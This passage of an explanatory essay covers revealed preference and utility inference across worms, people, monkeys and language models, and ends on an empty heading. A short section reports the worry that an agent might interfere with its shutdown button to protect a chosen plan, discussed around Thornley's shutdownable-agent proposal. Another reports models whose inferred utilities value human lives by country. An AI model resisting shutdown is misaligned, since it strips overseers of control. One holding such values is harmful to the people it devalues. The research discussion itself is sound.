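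Petersen then asked whether the rule gradually completes the system's preferences, which he calls trammelling. He argues that trammelling doesn't happen if the system foresees all its possible choices. He compares the system to a hungry and thirsty mule that can't rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but this doesn't mean it preferred hay all along.

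Unforeseen choices are harder. Suppose the woman takes the album instead of the egg and a dollar, thinking that this is her final choice, and then gets an unexpected offer to swap the album for the egg alone. The rule makes her refuse even though she can't rank the two, which removes some of her freedom. Petersen proved that this loss is limited if options fall into classes, where the system can rank any two options in the same class but no two from different classes. The system then always remains free to choose among the best options from each class. The woman, for example, could still choose either the best version of the egg or the best version of the album.

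Wentworth objected to Petersen that the rule only moves all the trammelling to the start. The system picks a plan, and from then on it behaves as though it had complete preferences that favour that plan. We may not know in advance which preferences these will be, but someone who has to live with the system cares about what it does, not what it might have done instead.

This matters for Thornley's later proposal to train AI systems that have no preference about when people shut them down, so that they won't spend resources on preventing or causing shutdown. If such a system behaved as though it had complete preferences once it had chosen a plan, it might protect that plan by interfering with the shutdown button. Petersen replied that Thornley's proposal includes further requirements that address this, and that his own theorems concern only whether the options stay open.

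The two of them came to focus on whether gaps in the system's preferences would show up in its choices. A single series of choices may fit a utility function even if the preferences are incomplete, but repeated choices can reveal more. Suppose an observer finds that the woman always takes the egg and a dollar over the egg alone, but when offered the album against either of these, she sometimes takes the album and sometimes doesn't. A utility function would have to give the album the same number as each version of the egg, which would make the extra dollar worthless to her. The observer can therefore rule out a fixed utility function if nothing else changes between the trials.

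This test works only if the system chooses at random between options it can't rank. *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (2025) defines a lack of preference this way, but Wentworth's original committee keeps whichever option it already has. To detect that committee's vetoes, an observer would have to give it mushroom pizza on some occasions and pepperoni on others, then offer to swap it for the other each time.

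## What have tests on animals, people and language models found?

The food choices of a roundworm with 302 neurons have passed GARP, a test that economists devised to check whether shoppers' choices are consistent. Katzen, Chung and colleagues (2023), in *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods*, offered worms two kinds of edible bacteria. They called the kind on which worms grow slightly faster high-quality (H) food and the other medium-quality (M) food.

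### How a worm pays for food

The researchers clamped each worm by its middle at the border between two streams of liquid, one carrying H food and the other M food. Its head could still swing between the streams, and electrodes recorded each contraction of its throat, called a pump. Each pump swallows about the same volume, so a worm needs more pumps to get the same amount of food from a less dense stream. A worm can't use the same pump in both streams, so pumps work like money. If a pump takes in $d$ bacteria, the price of one bacterium is $1/d$ pumps, and halving the density doubles the price.

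For example, suppose each pump takes in 2 units in the H stream or 1 unit in the M stream. A worm that makes 60% of its pumps in the H stream averages 1.2 units of H food and 0.4 units of M food per pump.

The researchers used seven combinations of food densities, each giving a different budget. Each worm faced only one budget, for 12 minutes, because a longer meal might have filled it up and changed its preferences. The researchers therefore tested the average choice on each budget. Some worms had spent the previous day on a plate with patches of both foods, and others had never encountered either food.

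In both groups, the share of pumps in the H stream rose as H food became more concentrated relative to M food. The worms preferred H food at equal concentrations, but they made most of their pumps in the M stream when H food was dilute enough. Neither group's averages violated GARP.

### How much does the worm's pass show?

These seven budgets were an easy test, because a random chooser passed 87% of the time in simulations by Katzen and colleagues. The researchers therefore fitted a curve to the worms' choices and used it to predict what the worms would choose on 11 budgets from an experiment with children, where a random chooser passes only 6% of the time. The predicted choices contained no violations.

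This prediction could hardly have failed, because Katzen and colleagues also proved that any curve of this shape satisfies GARP. When two budgets cross, one allows more H food and the other allows more M food. If a worm that eats some of both foods makes at least as large a share of its pumps in the H stream on the budget that allows more H food, it ends up with more H food and less M food there than on the other budget. To contradict itself, it would have to take more H food on the other budget, where each extra unit of H food means giving up more M food. With only two goods, choices that contain no contradictory pair can't form a longer contradictory cycle either.

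The proof applies to a share that never changes. A worm that made half its pumps in each stream, whatever the streams contained, would pass GARP on any set of budgets. Its choices would maximise the product of the two quantities, as those of the two sub-agents with separate budgets did. The real worms clearly responded to what was in the streams, but they would also have passed if they hadn't.

Another weakness of the comparison with random choice is that the simulations made one random choice per budget, while each of the worms' data points was an average over 6 to 28 animals. Averages of random choices cluster around an even split, as they did for Becker's shoppers. At the earlier example's prices of $(1,2)$ and $(2,1)$, one random shopper in nine violates GARP, but the average purchases of 15 random shoppers would violate it less than once in a thousand trials. The worms' averages therefore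 don't show that any individual worm is consistent. Katzen and colleagues mention other studies in which worms' preferences between pairs of odours were mostly transitive, with a considerable number of exceptions.

The worms' steady response to price is better evidence than the pass itself. Katzen and colleagues found that a formula often used for human shoppers fitted the average choices well:

$$U = \left(\beta\, q_H^{\rho} + (1-\beta)\, q_M^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

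Here $q_H$ and $q_M$ are the amounts of H and M food, $\beta$ is the weight on H food, and $\rho$ measures how readily one food replaces the other. Both $\beta$ and $\rho$ were higher in worms that already knew the foods. The experiment supports the claim that the average worm chooses as if it were maximising a utility function on these budgets.

It doesn't support the claim that the worm's choices serve an obvious biological goal. The worms ate a mixture on every budget. A worm that maximised H food would have stayed in the H stream, and one that maximised total food would have stayed in the denser stream. A worm that maximised growth would also have stayed in one stream. Worms grow at 0.50 per day on H food and 0.43 on M food, so M food would be better for growth whenever it was more than about 16% denser. Katzen and colleagues suggest that the worms may benefit from variety or from checking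 the other stream, or may be unable to keep their heads still.

### Does any neuron in the worm track utility?

Katzen and colleagues looked for a signal of utility by recording from AWC, one of 12 pairs of sensory neurons that respond to food. They switched the liquid between H and M food every two seconds, roughly as a swinging head would. AWC became active each time M food replaced H food. But across the seven combinations of densities, the size of its response didn't match the utility of what the worms ate, their preference for H food, or any of 18 other economic quantities. The response was largest when the two foods were about equally dense, so that density gave no clue to which stream was better.

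Katzen and colleagues concluded that AWC signals changes in food quality. They proposed a circuit in which some sensory neurons end a head swing early and others prolong it. If the combined effect grows steadily with the difference between the streams, the worm spends more time on the better side and its choices satisfy GARP. No part of this circuit would need to rank one mixture of foods above another. The researchers have not tested the full circuit. Nothing so far shows that the worm computes a utility function, although a utility signal could still exist in other neurons or be spread across several.

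The paper's reviewers raised this distinction. The title submitted to the journal *eLife* said that worms choose "exactly as if" maximising utility. One reviewer cited the phrase as an example of overly absolute language, and the published title says only "as if".

Another reviewer suspected that the worms were just following the concentration of a single attractive odour. Katzen and colleagues replied with a chemical analysis showing that M food releases more of the known attractants, although worms like it less. They also pointed out that worms feed more slowly on whichever food is unfamiliar, which they couldn't do if the two seemed alike. The reviewer still thought the simpler explanation possible, but had also noted that following one odour would produce consistent choices too. The disagreement is therefore about what the worm computes, and under either explanation its choices can be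 modelled as if it were maximising utility.

The reviewer who had criticised the title also objected that a worm makes many small decisions in 12 minutes, whereas people in GARP experiments pick a whole bundle at once. Katzen and colleagues answered that Samuelson's original theory was about how much someone buys over a period. Economists can analyse a full shopping trolley without knowing the order in which the shopper filled it. This is a good answer, since the theory applies however a bundle is put together.

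### How consistent are people?

Katzen and colleagues borrowed the 11 budgets from *GARP for Kids*, which tested 31 children aged about 7, 42 aged about 11, and 55 undergraduates. Each budget was a page listing three to seven combinations of bags of crisps and boxes of juice. The participants circled their favourite combination on every page. They then received the one they had circled on one of the pages, which gave them a reason to choose what they really wanted each time.

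| Group | Average violations out of 11 | Afriat's efficiency index | No violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged about 7 | 4.3 | 0.93 | 26% |
| Aged about 11 | 2.1 | 0.96 | 62% |
| Undergraduates | 2.0 | 0.94 | 65% |
| Random choice | 8.3 | 0.75 | 2% |

The random choosers in the table picked each combination as often as the participants did overall, so they shared the group's tastes but had no consistent preferences of their own. Even the youngest children chose far more consistently than they did. Unlike the worms, each child faced all the budgets, so these results concern individuals. Among the 11-year-olds, scores on a mathematics test were not significantly related to consistency, which suggests that choosing consistently between snacks doesn't depend on calculation.

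The researchers had first tried the experiment on economics lecturers and graduate students, who turned out to be unsuitable. Most of them chose as much as possible of one good, and explained afterwards that they knew this would satisfy GARP and wanted to avoid embarrassing mistakes. A utility function that counts only juice, for example, could fit such choices perfectly, even though these people cared more about satisfying GARP than about which snacks they got.

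In *Who Is (More) Rational?*, Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2013) tested a much broader group of 1,182 adults from a panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. Each participant divided points between two accounts on 25 randomly drawn budgets. At the end, the computer picked one budget and, with equal chances, one of its two accounts, and paid 0.25 euros for each point in that account. Points in one account usually cost more than points in the other, so participants had to weigh a higher average payment against the safety of an even split.

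The average efficiency index in the Dutch sample was 0.881, compared with 0.954 for students and staff who faced 50 budgets in an earlier laboratory experiment at the University of California, Berkeley. Most people's choices therefore fit a utility function only approximately. The Dutch average was 5.1 percentage points lower for older people than for younger ones, and 3.3 points lower for people on low incomes than for those on high incomes.

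Someone can also score highly while making bad bets, as in the earlier example of the betting tickets. A person who puts every point in the first account scores a perfect 1, even when points in the second account are cheaper. Choi and colleagues detected this by adding a mirror image of each choice, with the accounts swapped. Suppose a budget allows 50 points in the first account or 100 in the second, and someone takes the 50. In the mirror image, the budget allows 100 in the first account or 50 in the second, and the person again takes the 50. Each choice would have cost half as much on the other budget, so the pair violates GARP. Including the mirror images lowered the average index from 0.881 to 0.733.

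Choi and colleagues also compared the scores with household wealth. Among households with similar incomes, education and family circumstances, wealth was 15–19% higher for each one-standard-deviation increase in the index of the person who managed the household's finances. The researchers take this as evidence that the test measures a general ability to make good decisions. If they are right, people who choose consistently also tend to serve their own interests. But the result is a correlation, and a trait such as carefulness could raise both wealth and scores in an online experiment.

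The scores are much weaker evidence about how people choose. Choi and colleagues note that someone facing a complicated problem may adopt a simple rule, which could make their choices either inconsistent or perfectly consistent. If the choices are perfectly consistent, the inferred utility function would describe the rule, and might differ from what the person wants.

### Do neurons encode value?

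To find out whether brains compute utility, researchers have mainly studied the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes. In 2006, Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad let monkeys choose between different amounts of two juices. Katzen and colleagues report that the pair found neurons in this region whose firing followed the value of the juice the monkey chose, on a scale inferred from its choices. *Values encoded in orbitofrontal cortex are causally related to economic choices* (2020) notes that the activity of these neurons varies with the choices, and argues that their signals help cause them. Patients with damage to the region make irrational choices between options of different value, while their other high-level abilities remain intact.

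Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, dispute the usual reading of such results. They accept that the activity of many neurons varies with value, but consider the possibility that the brain doesn't represent value at all. Economists infer value from choices, so anything else that varies with an animal's choices will also correlate with value. Attention and readiness to act are candidates. Hayden and Niv's alternative is that animals learn directly what to do, without first working out what each option is worth.

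Suppose a monkey learns to choose between buttons A and B, which give 10 and 9 drops of juice, and separately between C and D, which give 2 drops and 1. It could learn a strong habit of pressing A in the first case and C in the second. A neuron that tracked the strength of these habits would fire more for the better button in each pair, just as a value neuron would. But when first offered B and C together, a monkey that had stored a value for each button would press B, for 9 drops, whereas one with only habits might press C, because it had usually chosen C and rejected B.

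A value signal may also exist without affecting the current choice. Recordings and disruptions of the orbitofrontal cortex in rats suggest that expected values there help another part of the brain learn which actions are rewarded, and do not directly drive decisions. The evidence for value-related signals in this region is therefore much stronger than the evidence that brains choose by comparing them, and only evidence of that comparison would show that a brain computes and maximises a utility function.

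### Why would value signals go wrong?

In *Irrational decisions reflect robustness constraints on value computations implemented by orbitofrontal circuits*, Bénon, Pessiglione and colleagues assume that the orbitofrontal cortex computes value, and ask why it makes mistakes. They reanalysed more than 22,000 trials in which two monkeys chose between gambles. Each gamble offered an amount of juice with some probability, and the monkeys saw the amounts and probabilities one at a time. About 20% of the choices were irrational in the sense that they didn't maximise expected juice. A monkey that dislikes risk could consistently make some of these choices, so the figure alone doesn't rule out a utility function.

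To find the source of the errors, the researchers trained artificial neural networks to compute the gambles' values correctly. They tried ten versions of this computation and kept the two whose internal activity was closest to recordings from the monkeys' orbitofrontal cortex. They then adjusted the connections in these networks so that they better predicted the monkeys' actual choices, including the errors. By one of the study's two measures, this also brought the networks' activity closer to the recordings, even though the researchers had fitted them only to choices. Networks adjusted to one monkey also predicted the other monkey's choices better than the error-free networks did.

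In the adjusted networks, a detail seen earlier left a trace that interfered with later ones, so the value of a gamble depended on the order in which its details appeared. The monkeys also gave too much weight to the earlier detail. A utility function over gambles can fit this effect only if the observer counts the same gamble, seen in a different order, as a different option. Like the systematic mistakes that Livnat and Pippenger described, these errors follow from the wiring and recur predictably.

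The adjusted networks transmitted less information than the error-free ones and used no less energy, as measured by their average activity. But they kept making good choices more reliably when the researchers disabled 10% to 50% of the units that combine the details. Bénon and colleagues suggest that irrational choices may be a side effect of natural selection for circuits that tolerate damage. This fits Bisin and Iantchev's argument that selection can favour robust designs over precise ones. However, the evidence comes from artificial networks, and only experiments on real circuits could show that the errors and the robustness share a cause there.

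The study can't settle the dispute with Hayden and Niv, because every network in it computed values of some kind. The monkeys' choices and neural activity also didn't show which of the two surviving types of network was right. One type computed a value for each gamble, while the other computed only the difference between the two values. If the brain computes only the difference, it can choose between two options without having a separate number for either.

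### What happens when people pursue two goals at once?

Most of these experiments force a choice between separate options, but a predator chasing two animals can steer between them. In *Neural basis of compositional control*, Chericoni, Fine and colleagues (2026) gave people a joystick and up to 20 seconds to catch one of two fleeing squares on a screen. Faster squares were worth more points. The participants were 50 healthy people and 19 patients who already had electrodes in their brains to monitor epilepsy.

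The researchers modelled each person as two controllers, one for each square, and a third component that sets how much each contributes:

$$u = w\,u_1 + (1-w)\,u_2$$

Here $u$ is the movement of the joystick, $u_1$ and $u_2$ are the best movements for pursuing each square alone, and $w$ is the weight on the more valuable square. For roughly 40% of the time, $w$ was between 0.15 and 0.85, whereas it would almost always be near 0 or 1 if people chose one target and chased it. The blended model also explained the movements better than a model in which people chase one square at a time, or one in which they merge the squares into a single target before steering.

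In the patients, neurons in the anterior cingulate cortex predicted large changes in the blend, and neurons in the hippocampus tracked its current state. Activity in the orbitofrontal cortex fitted a description of the squares' current value. Hayden and Niv had earlier argued against value signals, and Hayden co-led this study. Their argument is compatible with this finding if the signal describes the situation but is not a quantity that the brain maximises.

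This is evidence for a committee model in which sub-agents share control, much like the weighted mixture in Rossi and colleagues' circuit. It doesn't show that the weights maximise anything. The participants caught a square in about nine trials out of ten, so their steering served the task well, but the researchers didn't test whether the participants' choices fitted one utility function. A single planner could also sensibly steer between two targets to keep both options open.

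### Do language models have consistent preferences?

Language models are easy to test because they can answer thousands of questions about what they prefer. In *The emergence of economic rationality of GPT*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested an OpenAI model on budget problems like those that Choi and colleagues used, involving risk, waiting, sharing with others and food. The model's choices were more consistent than those of people who did the same tasks. But they became less consistent when the researchers stated the prices in an unusual way or replaced the budget with a list of bundles. Rewording the prices doesn't change what the budget can buy, so a single utility function over bundles can't explain the difference.

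Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked models which of two described outcomes they would prefer, for many pairs of outcomes. Because a model may answer differently when asked again, the researchers fitted a utility function that allows for chance. Each outcome $x$ has an average utility $\mu_x$ and a variance $\sigma_x^2$, and the probability of choosing $x$ over $y$ is

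$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

The function $\Phi$ turns the gap in average utility into a probability, which is 1/2 when there is no gap. More capable models had fewer cycles in their preferences, and this formula fitted those preferences better. Their utilities for lotteries were also closer to the average utility of the prizes, which expected utility theory requires them to equal. These results support the as-if claim for answers to this kind of question.

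The way a question is asked still affects a model's answers. Mazeika and colleagues asked about each pair of outcomes in both orders and combined the answers. A model that always picks the first outcome listed will therefore choose each one half the time, and the formula will record it as indifferent between them, although it is following a rule about position. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found that the preferences models express in surveys often change when the format of the question changes.

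Mazeika and colleagues also found that they could use a model's internal activity to estimate its utility for an outcome, and that this worked better in larger models. This goes further than the worm study, where the recorded neuron didn't track utility. But Hayden and Niv's objection applies here too, because information that an observer can read from a network may play no part in its choices. To show that the model uses this quantity to choose, researchers would have to change it inside the network and check that the choices change to match.

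The inferred utilities were not always ones a developer would want. For some models, the value of a human life depended on the country. A model's answers can therefore be consistent enough to fit a utility function without serving the goals its developers intended.

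## Can an observer tell what a system wants from what it cannot compute?

To tell what a system wants, an observer needs to know something about its limits as well as its choices. A chess player who loses every game may want to win but play badly, or may want to lose and be good at it, and the moves are the same in both cases. Similarly, an observer can treat the extra weight that Bénon and colleagues' monkeys gave to earlier details as a mistake or as a preference. The foraging animal that stays home when food is plentiful is making a systematic mistake, but it looks indifferent to large meals.

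### Splitting behaviour into a goal and a planner

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a chooser by two unknowns, a reward function and a planner. The reward function gives a number to each action in each situation, much as a utility function does. The planner is a rule that turns any reward function into behaviour, and it includes all the chooser's biases and limits. The observer sees only the behaviour and must find a planner and a reward function that together would produce it. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the chooser would do in every situation, so more observation can't help.

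Any reward function at all can be part of a pair that fits, because the planner might produce the same behaviour whatever the reward. Scientists usually deal with an excess of explanations by preferring the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. By this measure, three absurd descriptions of the chess player are about as simple as any description can be:

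- He wants nothing, and would make these moves whatever he wanted.
- He wants only to make exactly these moves, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- He hates making exactly these moves, and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

This is because a short program can compute the player's behaviour from the simplest pair that fits, by applying the planner to the reward function. A few more lines turn that behaviour into any of the three absurd descriptions, so each is at most a few lines longer than the simplest pair.

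A sensible description has to contain much more. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of people's goals and biases would have to state the size of each such effect. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that sensible pairs are therefore more complex than the absurd ones, but they don't prove it. The comparison also depends on the programming language, since someone could invent one in which the sensible pair has the shortest program.

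Another of their results doesn't need the conjecture. Any description that fits can be changed by reversing the sign of its reward function and giving the chooser a planner that reverses the sign of whatever reward function it receives. The two reversals cancel, so the behaviour stays the same, and the program is only slightly longer. An observer therefore can't use simplicity to distinguish a player who wants to win from one who wants to lose but consistently works against himself.

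This is a practical problem for anyone who acts on an inferred goal. Suppose a helper has no idea whether a person wants a door open or shut, and opens it with probability $p$. The helper is wrong with probability $1-p$ if the person wants it open and $p$ if the person wants it shut, and at least one of these probabilities is 1/2 or more. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general theorem that, whatever a helper does, there is some reward function for which its loss is at least half the worst possible.

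Yet people often agree about what others want. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that nobody can derive these assumptions from observation alone. For instance, most of us would assume that someone who spends his evenings studying chess openings wants to win.

Their argument covers only behaviour, and an observer who can look inside a system has more evidence. If she finds that the foraging animal's food part can send only one bit, she has good reason to attribute the missed meal to the channel. But looking inside doesn't settle the sign of the goal. A circuit that picks the largest of several signals also picks the smallest of their negatives, so an observer still has to decide whether a strong signal stands for something good or bad.

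### What if the model of the chooser is slightly wrong?

In practice, researchers usually supply the missing assumption by fixing the planner in advance. Inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, does this to infer a reward function from a series of actions. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) likens it to revealed preference. One standard planner always takes the best action. Another, the Boltzmann model, applies softmax, so that better actions are more likely but not certain. Neither planner is an accurate model of a person.

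Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors in the assumed planner still allow an observer to make a correct inference. If the observer wrongly assumes perfect choice, nothing guarantees a correct inference. An observer who uses the Boltzmann model will infer a reward function with the same best actions as the true one, as long as the chooser takes its best actions most often and every other action at least occasionally.

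Neither model is robust to a wrong discount rate, which sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) proved that however small the error in the rate, the inferred reward function can be almost unrelated to the true one. They had presumed in their 2022 paper that a nearly correct rate would lead to a nearly correct inference.

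A small example shows how this happens. Suppose foraging gives an animal a reward of 1 today and has no effect tomorrow, while staying home gives 0 on both days. The animal counts tomorrow's rewards at 0.90 of their value, but the observer assumes 0.91. She could then infer that foraging costs the animal 909 today and gains it 1,000 tomorrow, because

$$-909 + 0.91 \times 1{,}000 = 1$$

At the animal's real discount rate, those rewards would make foraging worth $-909 + 900 = -9$, so under the inferred function, the animal should stay home. With the correct rate, the observer might still have inferred strange rewards, such as a loss of 899 today and a gain of 1,000 tomorrow, but these would give foraging its true value of $-899 + 900 = 1$. A smaller error in the rate can cause the same reversal if the inferred rewards are larger.

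Another possible remedy, given this example, is to rule out huge rewards that almost cancel. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible reward functions may remove the bad cases, provided that the restriction doesn't exclude the true reward function. Their theorems concern what an observer can guarantee, and don't measure how often inferences go wrong in practice. They also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues, in which wrong models of the chooser led to large errors in the inferred reward, but better models led to smaller ones.

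An observer may not know what a person believes, either. Someone who always carries an umbrella may hate getting wet, or may overestimate the chance of rain. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that without further restrictions, behaviour doesn't determine a person's rewards, beliefs and discount rate together. To get around this, economists often make the strong assumption that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. When the goal is obvious, researchers can instead infer beliefs from behaviour. For example, a player serving in a game presumably wants to win it, so the choice of serves can reveal what the player believes about the opponent.

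### Charging for information

Another approach writes the system's limits into its objective. In *Systems of bounded rational agents with information-theoretic constraints*, Sebastian Gottwald and Daniel Braun consider a system that has a default probability $q_i$ for each action $i$ before it takes in its situation. It then shifts to new probabilities $p_i$, and pays more the further it moves from the default. It maximises

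$$E[U] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much information the shift requires, and a larger $\beta$ means a smaller penalty for using that information. The system stays close to its default when $\beta$ is near zero and almost always takes the best action when $\beta$ is very large.

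Suppose there are two options, A and B, with utilities $u_A$ and $u_B$ and equal default probabilities. If the system chooses A with probability $p$, its objective is

$$p\,u_A + (1-p)\,u_B - \frac{1}{\beta}\left[p\ln\frac{p}{1/2} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1/2}\right]$$

At the best value of $p$, a small change makes no difference, so the derivative is zero:

$$u_A - u_B - \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = 0$$

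Rearranging this gives the choice rule

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(u_A - u_B)}}$$

This is softmax again, now explained by a penalty on information. If the system chooses A 70% of the time and $\beta = 1$, the utility gap between A and B must be $\ln(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85. Compared with choosing evenly, the system gains $0.2 \times 0.85 = 0.17$ in expected utility and incurs an information penalty of about 0.08. If it always chose A, it would gain 0.42, but the penalty would be 0.69.

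With $\beta = 0.1$, however, the same 70/30 split implies a gap of 8.5. An observer who sees only the split can't tell whether the system has a weak preference and computes well, or a preference ten times as strong and computes badly. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, notes the same ambiguity in travel models, where researchers can rescale the rewards without changing the predictions if they rescale the noise to match.

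A wrong $\beta$ preserves the order of the options, which is why Skalse and Abate found that the Boltzmann model is robust to this error, but a wrong default can change the order. If the system chooses A 70% of the time by default, the 70/30 split fits complete indifference. If it chooses A 90% of the time by default, then with $\beta = 1$ the same split implies that the system prefers B by 1.35 but can only partly correct its habit of choosing A.

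The observer can separate $\beta$ from the utilities if she can change the stakes by a known amount. Suppose A gives a monkey one more drop of juice than B, utility rises in proportion to juice, the default is even, and the monkey chooses A 70% of the time. If A instead gives two more drops than B, then under the model the odds of choosing A rise from 7/3 to $(7/3)^2$, or about 84% of the time. Any other result would show that at least one of these assumptions is wrong.

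### Groups of limited units

Gottwald and Braun extend this objective to groups by subtracting a separate penalty for each unit. Some units select actions, while others only select which unit should act.

They illustrate this with a call centre that receives 24 kinds of call, divided into three topics, each with two subtopics of four kinds. The ideal answer to a call is worth 1, an answer meant for another kind of call in the same subtopic is worth 0.85, one from elsewhere in the same topic is worth 0.7, and any other answer is worth 0. A single unit would need about 4.6 bits per call to answer perfectly, since $\log_2 24 \approx 4.6$. One of the centre's ten units can process 1.6 bits per call, just enough to tell the three topics apart, and the other nine can process only 0.1 bits each.

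Of the structures that Gottwald and Braun compared in this example, those that sort calls in stages performed best. The strongest unit sorts calls by topic, three others sort them by subtopic, and each of the remaining six specialises in four answers. When the researchers weakened the first unit to 1 bit and strengthened the second to 0.5 bits, the structure that performed best instead had two units that examined each call separately, and their combined decisions selected one of eight specialists.

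This second structure also did best overall when Gottwald and Braun compared systems of up to ten units and three steps on 12 utility functions. The six best structures were all hierarchies, with more units at each later stage. The worst made the acting units rely on second-hand information about the situation. The ranking depends heavily on how much each unit can process, and most units in these tests had equal limits, so these results don't show that every brain or firm should be a hierarchy.

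The specialists show how a processing limit can distort the utility function an observer infers. Suppose a specialist receives only its own four calls and can process 0.1 bits per call. At best, it gives the right answer about 42% of the time and each of the other three about 19%. An observer who assumed $\beta = 1$ would infer that the right answer is worth 0.78 more than each of the others, when the true difference is 0.15.

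The specialist also never gives any of the other 20 answers. With several options, the choice rule multiplies each default probability by $e^{\beta u}$ and then rescales the results to add up to 1, so an answer with a default probability of zero stays at zero however useful it is. If someone sent this specialist a call about another topic, it would give a worthless answer, but that wouldn't show that it preferred worthless answers.

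### A test that costly attention can fail

These models assume a specific formula for the cost of information. In 2015 the economists Andrew Caplin and Mark Dean found a test that doesn't need one. *Estimating a Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model* (2026) explains that someone's choices pass the test exactly when they are consistent with optimal learning under some cost of information. Afriat's theorem similarly tests whether someone's purchases are consistent with maximising some utility function, and *Unifying Revealed Preference and Revealed Rational Inattention* (2021) describes a one-to-one correspondence between the two kinds of result.

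An experiment by Dean and Nathaniel Neligh shows how the test works. Participants saw 100 red and blue balls on a screen and had to say whether 49 or 51 were red. A correct answer earned 5, 40, 70 or 95 points, and each point added one percentage point to the chance of winning a fixed amount of cash. Paying people in chances of a prize means that, if they maximise expected utility, 40 points are worth exactly eight times as much to them as 5. Caplin, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning*, give the pooled results, which work out as follows:

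| Points for a correct answer | 5 | 40 | 70 | 95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 67% | 71% | 72% | 75% |

One condition is that people use what they have learned. When they answered "49", 49 had to be the more likely number, and it was. The other condition is that people could not have gained by exchanging their levels of attention between tasks. At 5 and 40 points, they earned an average of

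$$5 \times 0.67 + 40 \times 0.71 = 31.75$$

If they had swapped their levels of attention and attended more closely to the task with the lower reward, they would have earned $5 \times 0.71 + 40 \times 0.67 = 30.35$. The swap would have taken the same total effort, because it uses the same two levels of attention. The observer can therefore compare the earnings without knowing how much effort each level takes.

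If accuracy had fallen as the pay rose, perhaps because people panicked, the exchange would have raised their earnings without requiring more attention, so no cost of attention could have explained the results. The test is reasonably demanding, because if pay had made no difference and the four percentages varied only by chance, they would have risen with pay in about one in 24 experiments. But the results are pooled across participants, so, like the worms' average choices, they don't show that any one participant was consistent.

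For 5 points, people didn't make the effort to raise their accuracy from 67% to 71%, so avoiding that effort must have been worth at least $5 \times 0.04 = 0.2$ points to them. For 40 points they did make it, so avoiding it was worth at most $40 \times 0.04 = 1.6$ points.

Caplin and colleagues tested a rival idea, that people have a fixed capacity for attention and always use it as well as they can. Someone who could be right 71% of the time for 40 points would then do equally well for 5, and earn 3.55 points on average instead of 3.35. The fixed-capacity model failed in this experiment, and there was strong evidence against it when people recognised shapes or counted balls. It did not clearly fail when people judged the size of an angle, perhaps because they quickly reach the limit of what they can see and extra effort doesn't help. The predictions of a machine-learning system trained to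 find pneumonia in chest X-rays also fitted costly learning but not a fixed capacity.

### Is "optimal within its limits" an empty claim?

A critic could call this claim empty because an observer who chooses the limit after seeing the behaviour can make almost anything look optimal, as with the foraging animal's one-bit channel. At the extreme, a system that can do only what it does is doing the best it can, like the chess player who would make the same moves whatever he wanted. Caplin and Dean's test would also become empty if the observer could assume a new cost function for each level of pay, because their comparison works only if the cost function is the same in every task.

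The claim predicts more when the limits stay fixed while something else changes. Chandramouli, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *A Workflow for Building Computationally Rational Models of Human Behavior*, model people as maximisers with limited memory, perception and attention. They warn that a model with the wrong assumptions may fit the existing data well but fail after even a slight change in the environment. They advise researchers to decide in advance which behaviour a model should explain and how to measure its success. In their main example, a good model of someone typing on a touchscreen should also predict how that person would type on a different keyboard layout, or when errors mattered less.

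A limit can also imply which mistakes a system will make. Kellogg Insight's *Decisions, Decisions* (2012) describes how the economist Yuval Salant modelled someone choosing from a list as a simple machine with a limited number of memory states. Choosing rationally takes a state for every item on the list, and Salant proved that any machine with fewer states has some bias. The best machines with too few states favour items near the beginning or end. Psychologists already knew that people show similar biases when they vote or score competitors, so the match only modestly supports the model. A better test would be to give people longer lists, or occupy their memory with another task, and see whether the biases grow.

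So an observer can refute particular limits. But in the attention experiments the goal was already known, because the researchers set the points and assumed that people wanted more of them. When the goal is also unknown, the same kind of test gives only a range of answers. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) uses inequalities to estimate both the utilities and the costs of attention, and obtains a set of possible values for each. The constant utility function also satisfies Caplin and Dean's conditions, so the observer has to exclude it on other grounds.

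The conditions do rule out a participant who wanted to answer wrongly, since that person would have done better by swapping the two answers. But this inference depends on assuming that people use their information well, which is one of Armstrong and Mindermann's normative assumptions. It seems safe for people who can win money by counting balls, but less obviously safe for a system whose purpose we don't know.

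### Strategies that don't divide into beliefs and goals

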